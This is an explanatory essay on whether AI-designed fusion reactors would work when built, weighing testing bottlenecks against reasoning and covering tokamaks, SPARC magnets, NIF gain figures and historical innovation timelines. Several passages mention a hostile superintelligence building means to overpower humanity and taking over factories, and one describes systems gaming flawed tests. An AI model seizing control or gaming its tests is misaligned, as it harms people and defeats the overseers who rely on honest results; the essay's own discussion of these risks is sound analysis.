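# Why AI-generated designs for hard engineering such as fusion reactors may fail when built, and whether superintelligence could overcome this

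## What separates a design from a working machine

A fusion power plant would make electricity from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join to form heavier ones. Scientists ran the first fusion experiments in the 1930s, according to *Nuclear fusion*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Evroux, 2026). As of December 2026, no fusion plant supplies an electricity grid. AI systems have already settled several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and have begun to contribute to the theory of stellarators, one of the main types of fusion machine.

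If a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, produced a complete design for a reactor, the design could obey every known law of physics and still fail when someone built it. Unlike a mathematical proof, which needs nothing more once someone has checked it, a reactor design still needs steel, magnets, welders and several years of work.

Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, itself a record year, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), a repost of a Financial Times article. Forecasts of when this investment will produce electricity vary widely. The first commercial plants could connect to the grid between the end of this decade and the middle of the next, according to *La fusión nuclear acelera impulsada por la inversión privada* (2026) in the Paraguayan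 newspaper ABC Color. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of ITER, the international experimental reactor under construction in France, says in the Financial Times article that this "will never happen" within five to ten years. The American company Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, but Neuhauser's *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) reported in September that the company was hedging on its timeline.

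The next step in the European Commission's fusion strategy, published in early December, is more testing. The Commission wants two pilot facilities running by the early 2030s to reduce the risk of the first power plants, according to World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026). José Manuel Perlado, a Spanish nuclear physicist, told ABC Color that he expects those facilities between 2034 and 2036 and grid-connected plants four or five years later, around 2040.

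### The vocabulary, on a small scale

A plastic food box with a snap-on lid can illustrate most of the terms engineers use for this problem. The designer specifies a lid that grips the rim. No factory makes every lid exactly to size, so the drawing also gives a *tolerance*, the largest deviation from the specified size, shape or position that still lets a part do its job. For the lid, this might be a fifth of a millimetre. Before anyone cuts metal for the mould, a *simulation*, a computer calculation of how an object will behave, can estimate how much the plastic will shrink as it cools. The factory then moulds a few *prototypes*, trial versions made to find what the calculation missed.

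Suppose half of them leak because one thick corner cools more slowly than the rest and warps. The operator who has run the press for ten years knows to hold the mould shut a few seconds longer, but has never told anyone. This is an example of *process knowledge*, the practical know-how of making something, much of it never written down. The designer thins the corner, the toolmaker recuts the mould, and the factory tries again. Each round of designing, building, testing and revising is an *iteration cycle*.

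The cycle might take a few weeks for a food box, but it can take as long as a person's career for a large fusion machine. Evroux dates the launch of ITER to 2007, puts its construction cost at €18 billion to €22 billion, and gives 2039 as the expected date for running it on the fuel a power plant would use.

### Fusion in brief

That fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus collide hard enough, they form a helium nucleus and release a neutron. The neutron carries about four-fifths of the energy released. It has no electric charge, so magnetic fields cannot hold it, and it flies out into the surrounding structure, where a power plant would collect its energy as heat.

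Deuterium comes from seawater, but tritium is harder to get. Sven Linow, a German professor and critic of fusion power, estimates that the world has about 50 kilograms of it, according to *Miliarde de euro pentru fuziunea nucleară*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Half of any stock decays every 12.3 years. A plant would need several kilograms to start and would then have to make its own. The usual plan is to surround the plasma with lithium, which turns partly into tritium when neutrons strike it.

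Both fuel nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. This requires temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius, compared with about 15 million in the core of the Sun. At such temperatures the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. The plasma must stay hot and dense long enough to release more energy than was used to heat it. A solid wall cannot hold it, because contact would cool the plasma and damage the wall. Engineers have three main ways to confine the plasma without relying on a wall.

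A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped machine that confines the plasma with magnetic coils and a current driven through the plasma itself. Together, these make the magnetic field spiral around the doughnut, which stops the particles from drifting out. A *stellarator* produces this spiral almost entirely with external coils bent into complicated three-dimensional shapes. According to Mondaq's *FusionX*, an account of an industry conference in Singapore, the tokamak has the stronger record but runs in pulses, while the stellarator suits continuous output but is less proven at large scale.

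Laser fusion uses lasers, without magnetic confinement, to heat and compress a small capsule of fuel so violently that it burns before it can fly apart. Physics Today's *Harnessing energy from laser fusion* explains that only the fuel's own inertia holds it together, which is why physicists also call the method inertial confinement.

Laser fusion has produced the one clear case of *net energy gain*, in which the fuel releases more fusion energy than the heating delivers to it. Physicists call the ratio of the two Q, or usually target gain in laser experiments, so net gain means a ratio above 1. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a 192-beam laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, first achieved this in December 2022. Simpson (2024), a physicist at the laboratory, reports that 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The record, according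 to the laboratory's annual report (LLNL, 2026), is 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of 4.13, in April 2025.

Net gain in this sense is far short of what a power plant needs, because it ignores the electricity that the laser draws. A power plant would need a laser with an electrical efficiency of about 10%, according to Moses in *The Path To Inertial Fusion Energy*, a Livermore paper from NIF's early days, which cites 0.5% for comparison. At 0.5%, a laser uses about 416 megajoules of electricity to deliver 2.08 megajoules of light, so the record shot would have released about a fiftieth of the energy put in, as heat and radiation.

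The gain that a plant needs follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the plant turns 40% of its fusion energy into electricity. To run its own laser, it needs

gain × laser efficiency × 0.4 > 1.

The gain must exceed 25 with a laser that is 10% efficient and 500 with one that is 0.5% efficient, and at those gains the plant would have no electricity left to sell. The plant would also have to fire 10 to 20 times a second. For comparison, Moses cites a rate of about one shot every three hours. Magnetic machines don't need these lasers, but they use electricity to heat the plasma and cool the magnets. No fusion experiment has produced more electricity than its facility consumes.

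### From principle to daily operation

The physical principle of fusion is secure, but a sound principle can still lead nowhere if the effect is too weak or too expensive to use. The first serious test of this is the *conceptual design*, which settles the machine's size, main parts and expected performance, largely by simulation. AI already does some of this work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) reports that its MADA system took a hand-drawn diagram of a fuel capsule and a request in ordinary English, set up the physics simulation, and ran thousands of variations to arrive at a new target design. The weakness at this stage is that any effect missing from the simulation code is missing from every run.

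*Detailed drawings* then give every part a material, dimensions and a tolerance. Mistakes at this stage are often mundane, such as a bracket that blocks a pipe, a bolt that no tool can reach, or a tolerance that no workshop can meet. Engineers hold formal reviews to catch them. Type One Energy, which plans a 350-megawatt stellarator plant, completed the first such review of its design in 2025, according to POWER magazine.

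*Fabrication* tests whether anyone can make the parts repeatedly. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC around unusually strong superconducting magnets. Its first large prototype coil worked in 2021, according to the company's own account in Shankland (2026), *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*. The first production magnet for SPARC's main ring followed in December 2025. POWER describes this magnet, one of eighteen that the machine needs, as a 24-ton stack of sixteen steel plates with superconducting tape wound into their grooves. One of the company's engineers had worried that the production magnets would differ, which would have limited the machine and undermined trust in the computer models. By August 2026 CFS had tested thirteen and found them nearly identical. Even in this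 successful case, about four years passed between a working prototype and the first production magnet, because the company had to build a factory and learn to run it.

Small errors add up during assembly. Each part may be within its tolerance and the whole stack may still end up crooked. Welds pull metal out of line as they cool, and heavy parts sag. In a magnetic fusion reactor, a displaced coil distorts the field that holds the plasma.

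*Commissioning* is the stage when operators first run all the subsystems together. Subsystems that passed their separate tests can then interfere with one another, so operators raise the power in steps. SPARC, which in August was still some months from starting, will begin with a low-power "first plasma" and then move to stronger pulses. Shankland describes two possible routes to net gain, one with the magnets at full field and the plasma in a calmer state, the other with a weaker field and a hotter plasma edge. The designers also aimed for Q above 10, so the machine could fall well short of its calculated performance and still exceed 1. Engineers ordinarily use this kind of margin to protect against what they failed to calculate. Nobody will know whether CFS has enough of it until SPARC runs.

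A working machine also needs *reliable operation*, and short tests can't reveal problems that develop over long use. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, told NIF's users in February that growing damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy. LLNL traces part of the problem to a source of debris in equipment worn by some twenty years of use, and says it cut the maximum shot energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it refurbishes the modules. The staff have archived more than 98,000 problem logs over 22 years. A power plant firing ten times a second would fire as many shots in one day as a laser at Moses's comparison rate could in about 270 years.

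### Three meanings of "it would not work"

Someone who predicts that an AI's reactor design would not work may be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

One kind of failure comes from a wrong design, which fails even when built exactly as drawn. NIF would be a wrong design for a power plant, though its builders never meant it to be one. A planned upgrade should allow fusion yields above 30 megajoules from 2.6 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 12. A power plant with a 0.5% efficient laser needs a gain of 500, and more careful construction would not close that gap.

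A design can also be right but beyond what anyone can yet make. Critics could have said this of SPARC before 2021. CFS's chief science officer, Brandon Sorbom, recalls in Shankland that expert reviewers accepted the plasma physics and doubted only that the company could build the magnets. If the magnets had proved impossible to build, SPARC would have stayed on paper even with no error in its physics.

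The last is that people can make the machine, but only after costly trials. NIF's researchers had aimed for a target gain above one since 2009 and reached it in December 2022, as AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) recounts. Moses had called the earliest results "very promising". Some of those thirteen years went into changing the design, so workmanship explains only part of the delay. The record shot shows the effect of workmanship more clearly, because it used the same target design as an earlier shot but yielded 8.6 megajoules instead of 5. LLNL credits a better-made target and improved delivery of the laser energy.

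Before a machine is built, even specialists may disagree about whether its open problems need more engineering or rule the design out. A failed machine looks much the same from the outside in either case. Linow objects that nobody has shown a fusion plant can make its own tritium. Ulrich Sigel of the German laser-fusion company Focused Energy, whom Antena 3 also quotes, grants that there are open questions but regards them as engineering work that his country is good at. Weapons programmes have long made tritium from lithium in fission reactors, so the underlying reaction is not in doubt, but no fusion machine has yet recovered as much tritium as it burns. Patient trials may solve this problem, or the problem may make some designs unworkable.

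More intelligence helps most obviously when a design is wrong, because better reasoning can correct it. It is less clear how much intelligence alone would help when the process needed to manufacture a part doesn't exist, or when a reactor part must spend years under neutron bombardment before anyone learns whether it lasts.

### Two questions to keep apart

Does the first machine built from a design work? How long does it take to get a working machine, including the time spent on failures?

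The answers can differ a great deal. The maker of the food box can fail five times and still have a good lid within the year, because each cycle is short. ITER could work perfectly at the first attempt and would still have taken more than thirty years. A superintelligence might greatly improve the odds for a first reactor but not shorten its construction, or it might speed up building and testing so much that a failed first reactor would hardly matter. On both questions, opinion is roughly split among people who think physical testing will set the pace, those who think better reasoning can replace most of the testing, and those who expect a large but limited speed-up.

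## The case that physical testing sets the pace

People can believe that physical testing sets the pace and still accept that AI will far surpass human experts in physics and engineering. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, took this position in *Thinkism* in 2008. He granted that a machine smarter than its makers might well exist by 2045, but disputed other writers' prediction that it would then solve the outstanding problems of science within days. He thought they had confused intelligence with work. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that a problem can be solved just by thinking about it cleverly enough.

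Kelly argued that an AI could read everything ever published about cells and still not find out how they age, because nobody has made the necessary observations. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. No AI could study the record of nuclear fission experiments and come up with working fusion "in a day". An AI would need experiments, prototypes and failures like anyone else, and the time these take would often limit how fast it could progress. Experiments on living things, for example, take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks.

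Kelly did expect AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, and to ask questions that no human would. His fusion example is easier to accept than his general claim, because hardly any engineer expects a reactor in a day. An AI starting now would have decades of fusion experiments to read as well as the fission ones, and the essay gives no way to tell whether the wait would be three years or forty.

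### How long new technologies have taken

Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022) responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had argued that a hostile superintelligence could quickly invent and build the means to overpower humanity. Sokolsky accepted the danger in the long run but thought the AI would first need at least thirty years of trial and error, no matter how intelligent it was.

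Sokolsky attributed the apparent counterexamples to decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. He said the right comparison for something truly new is the Wright brothers. The first three columns below give his examples.

| Technology | Start and end of the count | Years | What else filled the time |
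|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | The Wrights' first work to mass production | 27 | Demand: some 200,000 aircraft flew in the First World War, about 15 years after the first flight |
| Submarine | The *Nautilus* of 1800 to a boat able to sink a warship | 63 | Little pressure to develop it |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's relativity paper to Hiroshima | 40 | Nobody discovered fission until 1938 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis in 1984 to mass production | 36 | The molecule broke down easily, caused inflammation and was hard to get into cells |
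| LED lighting | Experimental device to commercial lighting | 30 or more | White light needed a bright blue LED, which took years of trial in crystal growing |
| Digital photography | Early development to beating film on cost and quality | About 30 | Competition with a cheap, mature rival |

Commenters on the essay pointed out the wartime aircraft and the lack of interest in submarines. One also asked why the atomic bomb's timeline should start with relativity. The bomb took less than seven years from the discovery of fission, with a wartime government paying for several approaches at once. LED lighting and the mRNA vaccine support Sokolsky best, because researchers knew what they wanted and spent years on technical obstacles. The examples show that these technologies usually took decades, but most of them don't show that so much time was necessary.

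The vaccine belongs on both of Sokolsky's lists, at 45 days on one and 36 years on the other. That supports his point about earlier work, but it also makes his thirty-year figure hard to apply to fusion, because a superintelligence would start with working tokamaks, tested magnets and a laser that has achieved net energy gain. Its starting point would be somewhere between that of the Wright brothers and that of Lockheed.

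In a more systematic study, *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found similar delays. They traced thirteen technologies from invention to widespread commercial use, which took between 20 and almost 70 years. The car took surprisingly long, which they linked partly to incomes and economic growth, since people had to become rich enough to buy one. The times they measured also extend well past the first working machine, and they studied only technologies that eventually succeeded.

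Some energy transitions have been much faster. Elektor's *How Long Will It Take?* summarises a study of ten that took between 1 and 16 years, including France's switch to nuclear electricity in roughly a decade. Gross and colleagues report the usual objection that the quick cases mostly involved a ready substitute, a technology already in use elsewhere or an obvious benefit to the buyer. France built its reactors largely to an American design that already worked, so its decade shows how fast a country can copy a working plant but is little guide to how long the first one takes.

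### What money could have done for fusion

The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) separated the effect of funding from the effect of physics, at least in its projections. It set out five levels of effort. At the lowest, the planners warned, a practical fusion system might never be built. The middle level aimed at a demonstration reactor in 1998. At the highest, the government would grant every reasonable request at once and rush construction, and the reactor might run around 1990.

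By this estimate, more money could move the date from "never" to fourteen years away, but no closer. Much of those fourteen years was *serial time*, meaning time taken by steps that must be done one after another. Under the middle plan, the programme would build a series of large tokamaks, each bringing it closer to a power plant, with the demonstration reactor last.

The United States never tried the maximum effort. By about 2000 its fusion programme was, after inflation, at its smallest since the early 1970s. The years in which nobody paid for the next machine should not count as evidence that physical testing is slow. How many years to exclude is uncertain, because the fourteen-year figure was a forecast by officials who ran the programme, and the physics might have proved harder than they expected. In 1979 the General Accounting Office (GAO) warned that fusion's potential as a commercial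 energy source was still unknown.

ERDA's planners also noted that a programme could aim for an earlier date with the same money if it accepted more risk, moving to the next machine with fewer demonstrated results from the last. A superintelligence could save the most time here. If its predictions were reliable enough, a government could skip an intermediate machine and save perhaps a decade. But Kelly's argument implies that nobody could know the predictions were that reliable without building that machine.

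### Factories already have a job

Sokolsky's essay also quotes a commenter, anonymousaisafety, who was answering the idea that an AI could take over a factory and make whatever it liked. The commenter wrote that no factory on Earth runs entirely without people. Workers load the raw materials, carry half-finished goods between lines and test the results. Even a highly automated factory makes a particular set of products and needs physical changes before it can make others. A 3D printer handles only certain shapes and materials, and someone usually has to clean up its parts and bolt or weld them into something larger. Engineers normally design a product before its tooling, so they can't prepare a factory for a design that doesn't exist yet.

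Complex goods are slow to make even in a finished factory. A computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a plant. Buyers rarely notice because plants make the same chips continuously, but the delay becomes obvious when demand jumps. The commenter could easily imagine a superintelligence shortening the process, and asked whether it could get down to ten weeks or to one. Either speedup would need new machines, which take time to design and build.

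When each round takes 14 to 24 weeks, a design team that needs each result before starting the next version gets only two or three rounds a year, though a good designer would test many variants in each. Reactor parts take longer. Four years passed between Commonwealth Fusion Systems' prototype coil and its first production magnet.

A reactor project with willing human partners would have a large advantage over the hostile AI that Sokolsky had in mind, because it wouldn't have to replace human workers throughout the supply chain. His estimate of thirty years is partly an estimate of how long that replacement would take, so it doesn't apply to such a project. The project could also pay suppliers for priority and start on the magnet factory before the rest of the design is final. It would still face the obstacles that the commenter describes.

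### Skill without practice

The newest version of the case starts from how AI systems learn. Tom Reed, in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), thinks that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise on. He was responding to the expectation that once AI can do AI research, a data centre full of such systems will soon become superintelligent at everything.

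Programming is the exception, because the internet contains an enormous amount of code, which is what programmers produce. For most other jobs, it contains descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary but no games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help a model that has no examples of the work. Reed calls the claim about missing data "partly a guess".

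Reed also doesn't expect simulation to fill the gap, for two reasons. The first is that a system that practises against an imperfect test gets better at passing the test. In a well-known programming benchmark, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Reed's title refers to this problem, which economists call Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

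The other reason concerns markets. Whether a product is good depends on the preferences of millions of buyers, who reveal them only by choosing, so the data doesn't exist until someone offers the product for sale. Reed traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek. It matters for running a company or winning an election, and it would matter for selling a reactor's electricity. But it doesn't apply to whether the reactor works, which depends on physical laws that are the same whether or not anyone has measured the plasma.

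The arguments that remain for engineering are the need for practice, the missing data and the danger of optimising against a flawed test. Reed applies them to hardware in a footnote about drones. Reed grants that AI could already help people design drones better and faster, but argues that even a much later model would struggle to design a superior drone from start to finish without hearing from users and watching prototypes crash.

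Fusion engineers have better records than Reed's argument assumes. Experiments have produced measurements for decades, and the National Ignition Facility's archive of problem logs is much closer to a record of the work than to commentary on it. But all of this data comes from existing machines. No fusion plant has run for years at full power, so nobody has data on parts that have spent years inside one. Reed's argument is strongest where this data is missing. It shows that an AI would need contact with the physical world, but it doesn't establish a minimum length for that contact. Reed even allows that AI companies might build their own factories to get the data.

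### The argument in five premises

The full case depends on five premises. Premises 1 and 2 mainly concern whether the first machine works, and the other three mainly concern how long it takes to get a working one.

1. *How a new machine behaves depends on facts that nobody has recorded yet.* This is an empirical claim, truer of some designs than of others. A pseudonymous writer, chaotropy, in *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling* (2026), gives the example of the engine that lifted the Saturn V moon rocket. It took roughly 3,200 full-scale tests, about 2,000 of them in a programme to cure a destructive interaction between the flame and sound waves in the chamber. Engineers judged each new layout of the fuel injector by firing it.

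The best reply is that a better mind needs fewer facts. According to *Think Twice* (2013), an unsigned response to Kelly, several ancient civilisations had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight came in 1783. The example shows that people overlook things they could already make. It is less convincing as evidence that thought can replace tests, since anyone who had the idea would still have wanted to test the balloon before flying in it. But the 3,200 engine tests aren't a minimum either, because that is how many engineers needed with the computers of the 1960s.

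2. *Simulation cannot supply the missing facts.* This premise is partly conceptual. Kelly (2017) returned to the subject with the argument that a simulation can run faster than the thing it imitates only by leaving something out. Whether the omission matters in a particular machine is an empirical question, and the rest of the case depends heavily on the answer.

An experiment by chaotropy shows that a simulation can be limited both by its model and by the measurements it starts from. It used film of a real double pendulum, one arm hinged to the end of another, whose motion is chaotic. The standard equations, fitted to earlier film, followed the pendulum for a median of 0.91 seconds before straying by more than a tenth of its length. Two runs of the same equations, with starting points that differed only by the camera's measurement error, stayed together for 1.40 seconds. A smarter forecaster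 could therefore have gained about half a second. Predicting further ahead would have required a better camera, and even one ten times as precise would have added only about one more second.

Designers can reply that they rarely need such a forecast. One of Sokolsky's commenters argued that an AI could choose designs that are easy to predict and leave a margin for error where they aren't. Bridge builders do this routinely. Fusion designers have less freedom, because every design includes a plasma, which is hard to predict. But they need less detail than the pendulum forecaster did, because a plant depends on how much heat leaks out on average, not on the path of every swirl in the plasma. Sudden instabilities that end a plasma are harder to deal with, because averages don't help predict them.

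3. *Experiments take time that thinking cannot remove.* This is empirical. The AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, gave what is probably the best answer to it. Laboratories are short of good scientists, they observed, and it would be a strange coincidence if the same laboratories had also reached the physical limit on how fast experiments can go. More scientists would find faster methods, and so would an AI. Some experiments that seem to require waiting, such as those that depend on growing a silicon crystal, might give way to a clever small-scale test that yields the same information.

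Their argument is good evidence that experiments could go faster, but it can't show by how much. They admitted that some experiments might be impossible to speed up, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month. Testing whether a reactor wall survives five years of neutron bombardment could be one of these, unless someone finds a reliable way to cause the same damage sooner.

4. *The important tests must follow one another.* This is also empirical, and it varies with the size of the thing under test. *Think Twice* describes a laboratory machine that runs 1,536 chemical experiments at once, each with 23 billionths of a litre of the compound. Materials researchers can test small samples in much the same spirit. A government could build three different reactors side by side, but at billions of dollars each it would not build 1,536, and a fault common to all three would still send everyone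 back for another round.

5. *A very capable AI would still depend on factories and suppliers that change slowly.* This is empirical and, for now, true. The usual reply is that they change slowly because nobody is in enough of a hurry. *Think Twice* points to the Second World War and guesses that innovation then ran three or four times faster than before it. The author admits that the figure is subjective, and it is probably generous, because radar and jet engines both existed in working form before the war began. Even so, a speed-up of that size would be worth having. At three or four times the speed, ITER's 32-year schedule would shrink to between eight and eleven years.

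## The case that better reasoning can replace most testing

Most of the replies to Kelly so far have been about running experiments faster. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more ambitious reply in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a good enough thinker would need far fewer experiments.

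Yudkowsky and Soares concede that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for a result. But they argue that such minds would notice they spent most of their time waiting and would work on shortening the wait. They imagine a civilisation of people like Marie Curie and John von Neumann running at 10,000 times human speed. During a month-long experiment, each of these people would have the equivalent of more than 800 years to consider what else the experiment could measure and whether there was another way to get the answer.

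The paper concludes that the need for experiments is a much weaker limit than it seems, but doesn't quantify it. It lists six ways that reasoning can substitute for an experiment. Two parts of a fusion reactor are good cases for testing this list. Engineers can test a superconducting magnet on its own before assembly, but the worst faults in the wall that faces the plasma may appear only after years of neutron bombardment.

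### Six substitutes for an experiment

Sometimes earlier observations already contain the answer and nobody has noticed. Fusion researchers have decades of records, and an AI that read all of them might find an early sign of magnet failure that every human team had missed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that how much a learner gets from each piece of data isn't fixed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. *Think Twice* describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information.

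But those people already knew Napoleon's face, so they needed the 168 bits only to pick him out from other faces they knew. The teenagers had also spent their whole lives watching how things move. Old magnet data could help an AI choose among effects that engineers have met before. For the wall, the closest data comes mostly from steel irradiated in fission reactors, where the neutrons have much less energy than fusion neutrons.

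Thinking might also turn up a quicker test that is just as reliable. *Think Twice* suggests that an experimenter studying gravity could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber, thousands of times over, instead of dropping weights from a tower. This works because gravity treats the grain and the weight alike. A magnet behaves differently when it shrinks. Its own field pushes the coil outwards, and in a simple ring with no outside support

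stress = current density × magnetic field × radius.

A coil a tenth as wide, with the same field and current density, is under a tenth of the stress, so it could pass a test that would tear the full-sized coil apart. An AI would know the formula and could add a mechanical load to make up the difference, but the small coil might still crack in a different place. To test steel for the reactor wall, researchers can fire ions at it from an accelerator and do years' worth of damage in days. The ions stop close to the surface, so the damage isn't quite the same as in a reactor. Somebody has to compare the quick test with the slow one at least once to learn how far to trust the quick one.

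If no single quick test is reliable, an AI could run a great many unreliable ones in parallel. The typical error of their average is

error = √(b² + s²/n),

where *n* is the number of tests, *s* is the random scatter of a single test and *b* is the error that all the tests share. Suppose the scatter is 20% and the shared error 10%. One test is then off by about 22%, a hundred by 10.2% and a million by 10%. This would help with superconducting tape, because quality can vary from one length to the next and short samples are cheap. It would help much less with a thousand chips of steel that all sat among the wrong kind of neutrons. A clever experimenter would mix different kinds of test so that they didn't all err in the same direction, which is probably where intelligence would add most. At least one of them would still have to come close to real conditions.

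Human experimenters often change one thing at a time because the results are easier to read. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that when thinking is easy and tests are expensive, it makes sense to run several complicated tests at once and untangle the results afterwards. A team with one prototype coil could vary the current, temperature and mechanical load together and record data from hundreds of sensors. But this fails when two possible causes always change together. If a joint warms up every time the current rises, no analysis of the results can show whether the heat or the current damaged it. The reactor wall needs combined tests even more than the magnet does, because heat, neutrons and plasma erosion all damage it at once and may make one another worse. But a machine that could produce all three at full strength would nearly be a reactor itself.

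One proposal for faster test equipment uses biology. Instead of asking a laboratory to make many drugs separately, an AI might order one bacterium that carried the genetic code for all of them. One delivery would be enough because bacteria copy themselves. The AI might even design bacteria that responded to radio signals, so it wouldn't have to wait for technicians. Fusion researchers, however, would need magnet test stands and intense neutron sources, which are large machines that people have to design, build and repair. A commenter on *Think Twice* chose the Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator near Geneva, as the best current example of where intelligence helps least, because accelerators have improved much more slowly than computer chips. A magnet test stand could still be worth building because engineers would use it for every coil, but a new neutron source would be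 worth building only if it produced results well before the reactor itself did.

The boldest proposal is to skip the test and have the AI design a device that works under all ten of its best guesses about how things will turn out. Engineers already do something like this when they leave a margin, as SPARC's designers did. A magnet designer who doesn't know which way the coils will be displaced can add small adjustable coils to cancel the unwanted field in any direction. If a wall designer doesn't know whether the steel will last two years or ten, they can use panels that robots can replace.

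Precautions can conflict, however. A thicker wall takes longer to wear away, but its surface runs hotter and it absorbs neutrons that the plant needs for making tritium. Precautions also depend on the AI having considered the possibility that turns out to be true. Suppose a reactor has ten independent subsystems, and for each one there is a 95% chance that the AI's design allows for its true behaviour. The chance that the design allows for all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% each, it rises to about 90%. Better reasoning could therefore greatly improve the odds that a first reactor works, even with no extra tests. But the people paying for the reactor would have trouble telling whether an AI achieves 99% or 95% until it had a record of finished machines.

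*Think Twice* took a similar position in 2013. It accepted that experiments are necessary, but proposed choosing the most useful ones and running them faster, more efficiently and in parallel. It suggested that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. That ratio is a guess, but if it held for rocket engines, the 3,200 full-scale tests of the Saturn V engine would shrink to 32. It would help less with a reactor wall, where the length of each test is a bigger problem than the number of tests. An AI that needed one five-year exposure instead of a hundred run in parallel would save a great deal of money, but the testing would still take five years.

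### Relativity, GPS, space probes and the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of reasoning that outpaced testing is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. By their count, eight years passed before anyone tested it on new data. In 1919, Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun and found that the starlight bent as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait did not delay real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. In their view, scientists insist on new observations because people so easily fool themselves about old ones, and a more careful reasoner could treat old data as full evidence.

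The count of eight years is odd, because Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, only three and a half years before the eclipse. Counting from 1911 gives eight, but the bending of light he predicted that year was half the right size. He corrected it by further reasoning, without any eclipse measurement. That correction supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case better than the story they tell. Still, anyone who had built something using the 1911 figure would have been off by a factor of two.

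Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity because the theory had no adjustable number that he could have tuned to match it. Computer models of plasma often contain coefficients that researchers fitted to past experiments. When such a model agrees with those experiments, the agreement is much weaker evidence that the model is right, even to an honest reasoner.

The authors also think that a more capable civilisation would have found quicker tests. It could have built telescopes to observe the effects of black holes or, if it already had spaceflight, compared clocks on satellites in less than a day. The clock test can be that quick, but it needs satellites, and the first one flew in 1957 after decades of work on rockets.

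In 2008 Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim about relativity, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quoted this as a case of overrating intelligence. Yudkowsky meant only that the superintelligence would be considering the theory. It couldn't tell from the video that Einstein's theory was better than Newton's, because their predictions for an apple differ by around one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect. Similarly, an engineer can often list every way a weld might fail but can't tell which applies without examining the weld.

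The GPS example also needs correcting. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Neil Ashby, a physicist at the University of Colorado, gives a different account in the American Physical Society's *Matters of Gravity* (1997). A satellite launched in June 1977 carried the first caesium clock in orbit, along with a device that could adjust the clock's rate by the amount relativity predicted. Some people involved doubted that the effect was real. *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* says that others accepted the need for a correction, but that there was uncertainty about its size and even its sign. The operators left the device off for about 20 days and found that the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, against a prediction of 446.5. They could then switch the correction on.

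This design allowed for either answer, which was easy because the answers differed by only one switch. The operators still ran the test, but in orbit instead of on the ground. A reactor designer can do the same with anything that remains adjustable after construction, such as the current in a correction coil, but not with the composition of the steel behind the plasma.

Space probes are a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. Probe builders can't release something that doesn't quite work and repair it later, as software engineers do, so they take great care beforehand and include general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth. More careful thought would have been enough to prevent some failures in space. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones, the kind of mistake a tireless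 AI checker should catch.

But probe builders also test their spacecraft. They shake them on vibration tables and run them in vacuum chambers at the temperatures they will meet, because calculations miss things. These ground tests replace more expensive tests in space. Fusion engineers can do the same for magnets, as Commonwealth Fusion Systems has done for most of SPARC's, but they have no chamber that reproduces the inside of a fusion power plant as well as a vacuum chamber reproduces space.

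The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, is meant to show people working to remove their own bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome sequenced in the last two years using better methods and equipment. The speed-up in those last two years is more impressive than the 13% saved on the overall schedule. If more than half the work was done in the last two years of thirteen, the average pace in those years was over five times the earlier average.

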